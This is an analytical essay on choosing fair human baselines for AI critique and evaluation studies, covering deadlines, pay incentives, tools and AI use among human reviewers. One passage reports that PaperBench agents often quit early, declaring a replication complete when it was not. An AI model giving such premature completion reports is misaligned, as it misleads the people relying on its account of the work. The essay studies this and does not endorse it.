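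We shouldn't apply the 24-hour figure to critiques either. Critiquing a 40-line program takes far less work than rebuilding a paper's experiments, so human performance probably levels off within hours or even minutes. But the pattern behind the reversal does carry over, in which people start more slowly than the model and continue to improve after it has stopped.

### Equal minutes, equal cost or as long as each side needs

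A researcher could give the humans and the model the same number of minutes, the same amount of money, or as much time as each needs. All three options seem fair, but the choice can change whether the humans or the model do better in the comparison.

Suppose a person and a slow model review the same programs, which contain 100 known flaws. The person, one of the slow starters from the earlier example, would eventually find 90 flaws and costs $1 a minute. The model would eventually find 60 and costs 10 cents a minute. Each finds half of its eventual total in the first 50 minutes. In the last row, each reviewer stops when another 50 minutes would add fewer than two flaws.

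| Rule (invented example) | Person finds | Model finds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes each | 45 | 30 | Person |
| $50 each | 45 in 50 minutes | 60 in 500 minutes | Model |
| As long as each needs | 87 in 250 minutes | 56 in 200 minutes | Person |

Even when the person and the model have equal budgets, which one finds more flaws can depend on the size of the budget. With $100 each, the person would have time to find 68 flaws, while the model would still find 60. The model finds more only when the budget is below about $79.

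Most models are faster than the one in the example, but some are both slow and cheap. In the Wenzhou study of radiology reports, DeepSeek-R1 took longer than the slowest human reader. If the example model needed only five minutes to reach its 60 flaws, it would win when each side had 50 minutes and lose when each had 100.

In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour o1 run cost about $400 in API fees. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the same money would buy four hours of work from a machine-learning PhD, and o1 was still ahead at that point. With 36 hours each, the people were ahead.

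When each side gets as long as it needs, it is hard to decide when it has finished. Most of the agents in PaperBench often stopped early, either because they reported that the replication was complete or because they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers took away o1's ability to stop and changed its prompts to encourage step-by-step work, its average score over all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Extending the limit from 12 to 36 hours then added only 1.6 points. People who stop after finding one bug may likewise gain much more from using the time they already have than from a longer limit.

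A researcher can also end the test once scores stop rising. *PaperBench*'s agents improved little after an hour, so *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped its runs of those agents at one hour. That cap is reasonable for the agents, but it would have stopped the PhDs while they were still getting started. Humans and agents each need a cap based on how their own scores rise over time, and a newer agent may need a longer one than its predecessor.

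### Deadlines for working raters

People who rate AI answers for a living often can't choose how long they take. Bloomberg, quoted by OSNews, reported in 2023 that some contract workers had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Google's chatbot. The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no specific expertise in them.

In the US survey, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. These are the workers' opinions, and workers who are unhappy with their conditions may be more likely to answer a union's survey. The union, Communications Workers of America, didn't test whether the same workers made fewer mistakes with more time. But the workers know the tasks, and a three-minute audit of a medication dose leaves little time to look anything up.

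A representative baseline for these jobs would have to include the deadlines. Humans would probably score lower than in the 2024 study, in which contractors took much longer, so a model would have a larger lead. An employer could use that result to decide whether a model would improve on its current reviews. But before replacing anyone, the employer should also test the same raters with 15 minutes instead of three, because some of the model's lead may come from the deadline.

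## How do pay and incentives change what people find?

How long people look for flaws depends partly on how they are paid, and a flat fee per task rewards speed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, paid human experts $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. An expert who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, while one who finished in two earned $100. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI work, argues that pricing by the task pushes suppliers towards the cheapest labour and "the bare minimum review". Mercor isn't a neutral source on pricing, but the difference in hourly pay supports its argument.

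Hourly pay rewards presence, because a contractor who glances at the code earns as much as one who tests every line. A bonus for each confirmed flaw rewards search, although someone then has to do the confirming. A penalty for false alarms rewards caution. If a correct comment earns b and a false alarm costs f, a critic gains by making a comment only when the chance p that it is correct satisfies

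p > f ÷ (b + f)

If critics earn $8 for each real problem they report and lose $8 for each false one, they should report anything they think is more likely real than not. If the penalty is $24, they should report only problems they are at least 75% sure of. With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth submitting. Two equally skilled groups can therefore have quite different detection and false-alarm rates if they are paid differently.

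Bonuses can also backfire. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to classify distorted images with advice from an AI, and offered a bonus for correct answers reached without the advice. The bonus improved results when it applied only to images on which the AI was unsure. When it applied to every image, people pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. The maximum payout was the same both times. Similarly, a bonus per flaw could tempt critics to report one bug in three separate comments.

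### When should a contractor stop looking?

Suppose a contractor earns $10 per program and can always start another one. Reading a program and writing an acceptable critique takes 20 minutes and reveals two flaws. After that, flaws become harder to find. The last three columns show what the contractor earns per hour under three pay schemes.

| Minutes per program (invented example) | Flaws found, on average | $10 fee only | $10 fee plus $2 per flaw | $10 fee plus $8 per flaw |
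|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | **$30** | **$42** | $78 |
| 30 | 4 | $20 | $36 | **$84** |
| 40 | 5 | $15 | $30 | $75 |
| 50 | 5.5 | $12 | $25 | $65 |
| 60 | 5.75 | $10 | $22 | $56 |

On the flat fee, the contractor should stop after 20 minutes, having found two flaws. The $2 bonus raises earnings but doesn't change when to stop. The $8 bonus makes ten more minutes worthwhile. In general, the contractor should continue only while

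bonus × flaws expected in the next minute > total earned on this program ÷ minutes spent on it

No bonus would keep this contractor on a program for more than 30 minutes, because the easy flaws in the next program pay better than the hard ones left in this one. To get a more thorough search, the researcher has to limit how many programs the contractor can review. If the contractor has only one program to review and could earn $18 an hour elsewhere, the $8 bonus makes it worth searching for 50 minutes and finding 5.5 flaws.

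A model that finds five flaws per program would find more than this contractor does on the flat fee, but fewer than the same contractor does with one program and an $8 bonus.

### A bonus for finding typos

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested how pay affects performance on a task close to critique. They inserted 20 typos into articles of 500 to 700 words and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to list and correct every spelling error for a base pay of $0.50. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned 1,000 workers to receive no bonus, an extra $1 regardless of performance, or an extra $1 for finding at least 75% of the typos other workers found. They also told half the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base pay.

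| Change in pay or instructions | Effect on typos found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| $1 bonus for reaching the 75% target | +1.3 |
| Extra $1 for everyone | +1.3 |
| Guaranteed base pay for one typo, with no bonus | −1.5 |
| Bonus target of "25% of the typos others found" instead of "5 typos" | +1.9 |

The performance bonus raised the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. A gain of that size could reverse a model's five-point lead, but not a 20-point lead. The unconditional dollar worked just as well but cost more, at $1.50 per worker compared with $0.97. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers fear having poor work rejected, so they try harder when there is more money to lose. The drop among workers with guaranteed pay supports this explanation.

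The last row of the table, from a follow-up experiment, shows the largest effect, although it involves no extra money. Each article had 20 typos, so 25% of the typos others found was at most five, and the two targets were nearly the same. Workers didn't know the total and may have assumed that 25% meant more. Critique studies that report the pay but not what workers had to do to earn it may therefore omit the more important detail.

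The size of the bonus also mattered. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference, like the $2 bonus in the invented example. Larger bonuses helped more, but the gains tapered off as the bonus grew. A target of 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers thought they couldn't reach it and gave up.

Bonuses also helped workers spot differences between pairs of images. But bonuses made no significant difference overall when workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of heavily accented speech. Workers already got 95% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but a bonus doesn't make a heavy accent easier to understand.

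### When skill is the limit

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied people's pay for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped mainly when people could do better by trying harder, and introducing a small incentive mattered more than raising a small one to a large one. The paper also cites an earlier review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found frequent gains in detection tasks such as spotting typos but essentially none in problem-solving.

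One of the 74 studies, by Libby and Lipe, used a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Some people received a flat $2, while others received 10 cents per correct item and a chance of a $5 prize. The second group recalled 12.0 of the checks and the first recalled 9.8. When people only had to recognise the checks on a longer list, the scores were closer, at 16.3 for the second group and 15.8 for the first. Writing a critique from scratch is more like the recall task, because the critic isn't given a list of possible flaws.

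Code review draws on both effort and knowledge, and a bonus mainly increases effort. Effort can make up for some missing knowledge if the contractor is allowed to look things up. Camerer and Hogarth describe the two as partial substitutes, and warn that incentives can worsen performance. In one study, students had a simple formula for predicting which of their peers had won honours. Those paid for accuracy tended to abandon the formula and did slightly worse.

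Larger reviews disagree about the average effect of pay. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) combined 116 studies of individual incentives and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations. If reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, as the two senior radiologists in Cologne suggested, the gain is about 2.6 points. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from economics and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The remaining effect was weak in laboratory experiments and "zero or tiny" in field experiments.

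These averages cover many kinds of task, so they don't rule out the typo result. But they are a reason to doubt that better pay alone would close a large gap between people and a model.

### Paying journal reviewers

Experts may respond to pay differently from crowdworkers. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested the effect of pay on its own peer reviewers. From September 2023 to March 2024, it alternated between two-week blocks in which it offered invited reviewers $250 per review and blocks in which it offered nothing. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, June 2025) reports the results. The quality scores below come from the group's conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*.

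| Outcome | No payment | $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% |
| Invitations that led to a review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score from editors, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.20), while the difference in completed reviews just reaches significance (p = 0.04). Among reviewers who accepted, about 94% of those who were paid sent in a review, compared with 88% of those who were unpaid.

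Reviewers earned $250 for completing a review, regardless of how many flaws they found. Completion improved and the quality score did not change, but this does not show whether a bonus for finding more flaws would have an effect. The quality score is also a weak measure of detection, because editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews and judged overall quality without a list of known flaws.

This result is relevant to the comparison by Kim and colleagues, who used ordinary journal reviews as their human baseline. It suggests that paying reviewers a flat fee might have made more of them available without making their reviews much better.

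### Why METR distrusts its own human baseline

Payment caused a more serious problem for METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The researchers also calculated a time horizon for these people. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, so the researchers expected a human horizon of about eight hours, but it was about 1.5 hours.

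Kwa and colleagues call this figure "artificially low" because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. The scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. Some people also lacked the expertise for a task or stopped for unclear reasons.

METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, shows how pay could change what people find. The base rate was $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of $50 for each hour the task took people on average, and the fastest person to complete it received a further $100 for each of those hours. The notice mentions a recent pay rise, so some people in the 2025 study may have worked for less.

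If a task takes eight hours on average, the bonus for success is $400. A contractor who works the full eight hours with a 60% chance of success can expect a bonus of $240, or $30 an hour on top of the base rate. Guessing after one hour with a 10% chance of being right has an expected bonus of $40 for that hour. A correct guess would probably also win the $800 speed bonus, which would raise the expected bonus by up to $80. Moving on to a one-hour task with a 90% chance of success has an expected bonus of $45. Since the base rate is the same in every case, guessing or moving on pays better per hour than working the full eight hours.

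Whether the people in METR's study were ahead of the models depends on which human figure is used. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Both models are above the measured human horizon and below the expected eight hours. Both comparisons are uncertain because nobody tested the eight-hour expectation, the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20, and Kwa and colleagues caution against comparing the human horizon directly with a model's.

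The incentive to give up also biases METR's results in the opposite direction. METR estimates a task's length only from successful attempts, so when slower people quit, the task looks shorter than it is, which makes the models' horizons look shorter too. METR says it left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and acknowledges that counting those attempts as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths.

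*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an outside analysis, estimates how much using better-motivated people might change the comparison with models. METR's data imply that its participants would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks. On that baseline, the analysis projected that models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026. Assuming that well-motivated people would complete 80% of them moved the date to April 2027. The gap of about seven months is more informative than the dates themselves, which depend on a curve fitted to a small number of models. The 80% is hypothetical, because nobody repeated the tasks with better incentives.

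### Would better pay have produced longer reviews?

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues attributed their contractors' deficit mainly to short reviews. Weak incentives could have caused the short reviews, but the paper doesn't report how much the contractors were paid or on what basis. OpenAI's 2022 study paid by the hour. Neither study varied pay at random, so evidence about its effect has to come from related tasks such as proofreading.

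The 2024 contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a critique, which is a small clue to how they were paid. People on a flat fee with plenty of other tasks would have had reason to finish a short program sooner. A long session with few comments is more like what an unmotivated person would do on hourly pay. But a conscientious person who ran the code several times and couldn't find the bug would also take a long time and write few comments.

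A randomised trial could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would give all contractors the same programs and hourly rate. Half would also receive a bonus for each confirmed flaw and a penalty for each false alarm. Everyone would review a fixed number of programs, so nobody could gain by skipping the hard flaws. If the bonus group found many more flaws, weak incentives were holding contractors back. If they spent longer without finding more, ability would be the likelier limit. If neither time nor flaws found changed, the result would be harder to interpret, since the bonus might have been too small or the contractors might already have been doing their best.

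Researchers could also go back to each contractor afterwards, show them the lines containing the bugs they missed, mixed with sound ones, and ask what, if anything, is wrong. A contractor who immediately explains a bug had the knowledge to find it and probably didn't look closely enough. One who still can't see it needs more knowledge, so a bonus is unlikely to help.

As a cheaper first step, Ho and colleagues recommend paying a small group a fixed amount and checking whether people who spend longer do better. In their typo task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but they found no significant association between time and performance in transcription. OpenAI could run this check on its 2024 data if it recorded how long each critique took. A positive association wouldn't prove that effort causes better reviews, because more skilled people may choose to work longer.

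If contractors' detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the full trial would need about 84 contractors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one from the typo bonus.

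## Which tools may the humans use, and is AI among them?

A bonus makes people try harder, but that won't help much if a bug appears only when the program runs and they can't run it. Tools are the last item in h(group, time, pay, tools), and people and models rarely have the same ones.

In OpenAI's 2024 study, the human contractors had more tools than CriticGPT. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT received a question and an answer as text and returned a critique as text, and McAleese and colleagues describe no tool that would have let it run code. Worse tools therefore can't explain why the contractors caught fewer bugs. If CriticGPT had also been able to run the programs, its lead would probably have been larger.

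The contractors were allowed to run the code, but the paper doesn't report how many did. A contractor who never ran anything had, in practice, the same tools as the model.

### What the journal reviewers opened

In their study of *Nature*-family reviews, Kim and colleagues gave each AI reviewer a command line, a file editor and web search. The models could open the manuscript, the figures, any supplementary files and, for 74% of the papers, the source code. The researchers instructed them to run the code where possible and to look for related papers.

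Much less is known about the journal reviewers. They could search the web and probably had most of the same files, but their published reviews don't record what they opened. A scientist who graded the reviews was impressed that a model had checked the code, and added that doing so regularly "would consume a substantial amount of time". Of 132 comments on the strengths of the AI reviewers, 28 were about inspecting code. So the journal reviewers may well have had the code but not checked it. In that case the model's advantage came more from time spent on the code than from access to it, and a reviewer paid to spend a few hours on the code could have matched some of that advantage.

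The models wrote their reviews around December 2025, but the papers had appeared in journals from January 2020 onwards, so the models could also cite research that didn't exist when the human reviewers were writing. Nine of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses concerned this advantage. The researchers stopped the models from finding the published paper or its reviews by removing four publishers' and preprint sites from the search results and telling the models to stay away from them.

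### Difficult diagnoses without a search engine

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows how a restriction on tools can become the main objection to a result. The study tested diagnosis rather than critique, but the same objection could be raised about any human baseline. The researchers turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The physician or model starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors who debate what to do next.

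| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 21 physicians, average | 19.9% |
| Best physician | 41% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.3% |
| o3 (2025) with a plain prompt | 78.6% |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper version | 79.9% |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate version | 85.5% |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This difference in cases doesn't explain the gap, since MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on those 56.

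The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the case reports are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure what the physicians could do by themselves. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* by King and Nori (2025), describes the restriction as enabling "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

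Critics objected that doctors don't work that way. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, call textbooks, colleagues and the other missing aids "the core resources that define contemporary medical practice". Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give the result less weight for the same reason, and because Microsoft was testing its own system. Nori and colleagues largely concede the point, calling their physician figure a first-order approximation and noting that real doctors can consult textbooks, colleagues or a chatbot.

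In one sense the rule was even-handed, because the researchers describe no search tool for the models either. But a language model has trained on far more medical text than anyone can remember, so losing access to books handicaps a physician more than a model. The physicians also had no colleagues to consult, while MAI-DxO had a simulated panel of doctors, and its best score came from several such panels working in parallel. One model plays all the doctors, so they add no knowledge, but they do provide the second look that a colleague might.

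The 19.9% is still a fair estimate of how these generalists do on very hard cases from memory, at about 12 minutes per case. The problem comes when a claim leaves out those conditions. King and Nori's post opens with a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians" and mentions only near the end that the physicians worked without textbooks.

### How much would search have helped?

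*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study from Google, used the same kind of case and did measure the value of tools. Twenty clinicians each listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list with either search engines and standard medical resources or those plus a language model. The study measured how often the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the list.

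| Condition (2023) | Correct diagnosis in the top ten | Gap to the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 33.6% | 25.5 points |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% | 14.7 points |
| Clinicians with search and the model | 51.7% | 7.4 points |
| Model alone | 59.1% | – |

Search closed about two-fifths of the gap between the clinicians and the model. If it had added the same 11 points in Microsoft's study, the physicians would have averaged about 31% and the best of them would have scored about 52%, both far below 80%. The comparison is rough, because a list of ten is easier to get right than a single diagnosis and the Google clinicians saw the whole case at once. Still, the ban probably inflated Microsoft's headline ratio without changing which side scored higher.

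Microsoft could also have allowed some searching. Kim and colleagues faced the same problem, since the answers were on known websites, and they blocked those sites instead of banning search. Microsoft could have given physicians offline textbooks, or a browser that hid the journal and any AI summaries. Such a filter would be imperfect, since other sites may discuss a famous case. The problem hardly arises for critiques of unpublished work. Nobody can look up the bugs in a program that ChatGPT wrote yesterday, so there is less reason to stop reviewers from searching in a critique study.

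### When the human critic uses a chatbot

Banning AI is easier to justify, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's critique isn't a human baseline. Contractors paid a fixed fee have a strong incentive to do this. The contractor in the earlier example earned $10 for 20 minutes of work, or $30 an hour. If getting a critique from a chatbot and tidying it up takes four minutes, the same fee comes to $150 an hour.

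Suppose a share q of the critics secretly use AI. If h is the score of people working unaided and a is the score of those who use AI, the study will measure

measured human score = (1 − q) × h + q × a

The table shows what happens when 40% of critics do this. The scores are flaws found out of 100.

| Invented case, q = 40% | Unaided people | People using AI | Measured "human" score | Tested model | Model's true lead | Model's measured lead |
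|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors paste the tested model's critiques | 45 | 60 | 51 | 60 | +15 | +9 |
| Contractors check and add to its critiques | 45 | 75 | 57 | 60 | +15 | +3 |
| Experts paste the tested model's critiques | 70 | 60 | 66 | 60 | −10 | −6 |
| Experts paste a weaker chatbot's critiques | 70 | 50 | 62 | 65 | −5 | +3 |

When the humans paste in critiques from the tested model, the result always moves towards a tie, whoever is ahead. It can't reverse, because the measured human score stays between the humans' unaided score and the model's. A reversal must have another cause, such as good experts handing the job to a different chatbot that writes worse critiques than they do, as in the last row.

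OpenAI's 2024 data indicate roughly how large the effect could be. McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques starting from a CriticGPT draft. On naturally occurring bugs, graders preferred these assisted critiques to unaided human ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones in 62.8%. These rates correspond to odds of about 1.53 to 1 and 1.69 to 1. Under the Elo model, which the paper uses to combine comparisons, dividing the second odds by the first gives CriticGPT odds of about 1.1 to 1 against an assisted contractor. So if every supposedly unaided contractor had started from a CriticGPT draft, CriticGPT's preference rate would have been about 53% instead of 63%.

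The paper doesn't say whether unaided contractors could use chatbots. They didn't have access to CriticGPT, so any who used a chatbot would have used something like ChatGPT. Graders preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT in 62.7% of comparisons, almost exactly the rate at which they preferred it to people, so wholesale pasting from ChatGPT would have barely changed the headline figure. It would have changed the other measures, because ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did and raised more false alarms. The contractors' low rate of false alarms is some evidence that few of them were pasting.

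AI use also affects a pooled panel, which is valuable because its members find different things. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the reviews that papers received at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the number of criticisms per review barely changed, but the number of new problems a third reviewer added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. In the same two years, a pair of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than an unflagged pair on the same paper. Gusev doesn't claim that AI caused the whole change, and overlap also rose among unflagged reviews. But if reviewers are consulting similar chatbots, a panel of three provides fewer than three independent readings, even when each member has become a better critic.

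### How many peer reviewers use AI?

Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half of reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing. The share of reviews written with AI help may be much lower, since the survey figure counts anyone who has ever used it. Their own human baseline could include such reviews. It draws on reviews of papers published up to October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and their description of how they selected and processed the reviews doesn't mention screening for AI text. If some reviewers had AI help, the study is not purely a comparison of AI with unaided people.

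Detectors give estimates for individual reviews, but these are hard to interpret because a flag can mean that a model wrote the review or only polished its language. Gusev's detector flagged all of 5,000 fully generated reviews, but also 39.5% of human reviews after a model had polished the language. False accusations are a lesser problem, since it almost never flags reviews from before 2023. It flagged close to 45% of ICLR reviews in 2026. A 2025 estimate by Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs, which Gusev cites, was 21%.

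If g is the share of reviews that a model generated and p the share that it polished, then, ignoring the few false flags,

flagged share ≈ g + 0.395 × p

A flagged share of 45% could mean that models generated 45% of the reviews and polished none, or that they generated 9% and polished the other 91%. The difference matters for a human baseline because a polished review still contains the reviewer's own criticisms, while a generated one contains the model's. The true figures probably lie between these extremes, and the 39.5% flag rate for polished reviews would change with other models and prompts.

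### Keeping AI out

The easiest safeguard is to forbid AI and trust people to comply. Microsoft did this, and the physicians' scores suggest that most complied, since anyone who looked up the cases should have done much better than 20%. Scores can reveal cheating only when it would produce conspicuously good answers, which it wouldn't in peer review. Gusev describes a randomised trial at the ICML conference in 2026, in which some reviewers were banned from using language models and others could make limited use of them. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and scores and decisions were almost the same. Either limited use makes little difference or many people ignored the ban, and we can't tell which from those outcomes alone. The outcomes also don't include how many real flaws each group found.

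Monitoring can help enforce a ban on AI. A detector costs little, but it can't tell afterwards whether a reviewer took a criticism from AI or only the wording, and Gusev warns against using the detector's labels to act against an individual reviewer. Recording people's screens or keystrokes provides better evidence, but it is intrusive, misses AI use on a phone, and may put off the busy experts researchers most want to recruit.

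Supervised sessions are the most reliable option and the most expensive. Kim and colleagues used 218 human reviews. If each took 2.4 hours, the time reported by reviewers for one medical journal, supervising them all would take around 520 hours, more than the 469 hours the scientists spent grading. Researchers would be tempted to save money by shortening the sessions, and the time limit would then lower the human score. A locked-down computer can also remove tools that people ought to have, such as their own code editor or reference library.

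Researchers can avoid the problem altogether by using human critiques written before chatbots. OpenAI's 2022 study does, because it came out five months before ChatGPT. But old papers and programs have been online for years, so a new model may have trained on them and on the corrections and discussions that followed. Nori and colleagues therefore kept their newest cases for the final test. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

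Using older papers makes it less likely that the human reviewers had help from AI but more likely that the model saw the papers in training, so no publication date avoids both problems. Supervised reviews of new work that has never been online would avoid both, but someone would have to produce the work and pay for the supervision. A cheaper check is to split an existing set of human reviews at the end of 2022 and see whether the human score changes. Kim and colleagues' papers span that date, although 82 papers may be too few to show a modest shift.

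### When professionals no longer work unaided

In some jobs, people now work with AI, so a study whose safeguards successfully prevent its use won't measure how they usually work. If most reviewers at a journal consult a chatbot, a representative baseline for that journal includes the chatbot. An unaided score is still a valid measure of what people can do alone, but a model that beats it hasn't necessarily improved on current practice.

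How common AI use has become depends on the occupation. Margondai and colleagues cite a late-2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of US workers said that AI did at least some of their work. So for most jobs at that time, a baseline of people working without AI was still normal. AI use was already more common in machine learning peer review.

Allowing AI doesn't necessarily produce the strongest human score. In Google's study, clinicians with the model's help did worse than the model alone. In OpenAI's study, assisted contractors raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT, but graders liked their critiques slightly less. People reject some of the model's good suggestions as well as bad ones. An assisted group's score also depends on which model they used and how much practice they had with it, so the score becomes outdated as quickly as the model does.

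People who use AI every day may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where the doctor searches for growths called adenomas. Margondai and colleagues describe an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This may not reflect a loss of skill, because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. If using AI does erode skill, and does so in reviewing too, a human baseline that bans AI would come from people who are out of practice and would understate what professionals could do before they had the tool.

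The ban also affects who takes part. In a hypothetical group of 100 code reviewers, 60 normally use AI and 40 don't. Without AI, the 60 would find 45 flaws each and the 40 would find 55, so the average is 49. A study that bans AI recruits all 40 non-users but only 15 of the others, because the rest don't want to do by hand what a tool does for them in minutes. Its human baseline will be about 52. If the regular AI users were instead the better reviewers, the baseline would be too low, and researchers can't tell which way it is biased from the volunteers alone.

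Tasks can drop out too, because reviewers who are allowed to choose which programs they review will tend to skip the long or unfamiliar ones, where they would most want help. The remaining programs will be easier for an unaided person.

As more people come to rely on AI, fewer will be willing to work without it, and those who are will probably be less typical. Researchers can at least measure this loss by recruiting people and fixing the list of programs before anyone knows whether AI is allowed, then assigning the rule at random and counting how many people and programs drop out under each rule. If 5% of people leave under the ban, the unaided score still applies to roughly the group the researchers set out to test, but if 50% leave, it applies only to the half who stayed.

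## Which baseline fits which claim, and what should a study report?

Researchers have to decide what they want to claim before they recruit anyone, because different claims need different people and conditions.

| Claim | Baseline it needs | Result that wouldn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The critic would improve our current labelling" | The contractors now employed, with their real deadlines, pay and tools | A lead over crowdworkers, or over contractors working to a tighter deadline than usual |
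| "The model reviews as well as professionals" | Practising experts with their usual tools, including AI if they normally use it | A lead over contractors, or over experts without their tools |
| "The model finds what people cannot" | The best-attainable baseline, including a pooled panel | A lead over typical contractors or a single expert |

The first claim is about changing a process, so the most direct test compares contractors who have the critic with contractors who don't. OpenAI led its 2024 announcement with such a result, reporting that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. The model's own lead over unaided contractors matters more if the developer plans to replace the contractors.

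Testing the second claim requires a margin for "as well as." A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a deficit would matter, say five points, and then collect enough data to rule out a deficit that large.

The third claim depends on which flaws each side found, as well as how many. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 flaws, a panel finds 75, and 50 are on both lists. The panel found 15 more flaws than the model, but the model found 10 that every panel member missed. This still doesn't show that people cannot find those 10, since another panel might. The data can support a narrower claim, such as "three experts missed these flaws in four hours each".

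### The argument for representative contractors

McAleese and colleagues used contractors typical of those who produce ChatGPT's training data, while accepting that better reviewers exist. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A developer wants a critic so that fewer mistakes get past the people who label its training data.
2. The critic can help only with mistakes that those people would otherwise miss.
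3. The contractors in the study miss about as much as the contractors at work do.
4. Catching more mistakes in the labels leads to a better model.

If all four hold, a comparison with these contractors estimates the benefit of using the critic. A brilliant engineer's ability to catch a bug doesn't matter if that engineer never labels the data.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third requires both the people and the conditions to be representative. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique, and the paper doesn't report how long they spend on ordinary labelling. If they usually spend ten minutes, they probably miss more at work than they did in the study, and the critic would help more than the study suggests.

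McAleese and colleagues describe the fourth premise as an assumption. Ideally, they would have trained models on labels made with and without the critic and compared the code those models wrote, but this was too expensive. They add that the premise could fail if the critic introduces consistent biases of its own into the labels, because those biases could make the trained model worse even though the contractors catch more bugs.

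A representative sample also goes out of date. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes an AI-training workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A developer hiring from that pool today can't assume its contractors miss what OpenAI's contractors missed in 2024.

### Lost qualifiers and better reviewers

One objection is that readers forget which people the researchers tested. Tom's Guide, for example, ran the headline *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help* above an article that reports the 60% figure for people with CriticGPT's help. The headline has some basis, because CriticGPT's own critiques did slightly better than those people wrote with its help, but nobody could tell from it that the humans were contractors. McCaslin and colleagues point out that AI developers, similarly, may report that a model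 scored "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise.

This objection is to how people describe the result, not to the four premises. Developers can reduce the problem by naming the human comparison group wherever they state the result, including in the abstract and the announcement. For example, they could replace "catches more bugs than humans" with "catches more bugs than the contractors who label our data", which is only a few words longer.

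A more serious objection is that the developer decides who labels the data. It could hire better people or pay the same people to take longer, so the mistakes they miss are partly its own choice. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that on 4 December 2026, hourly pay for the same kind of work typically differed more than fourfold between the highest-paying and lowest-paying platforms, for jobs open to US residents. Higher pay doesn't guarantee better reviewers, but a developer who has never tried it can't know how much of the critic's advantage people could have matched if they were paid more.

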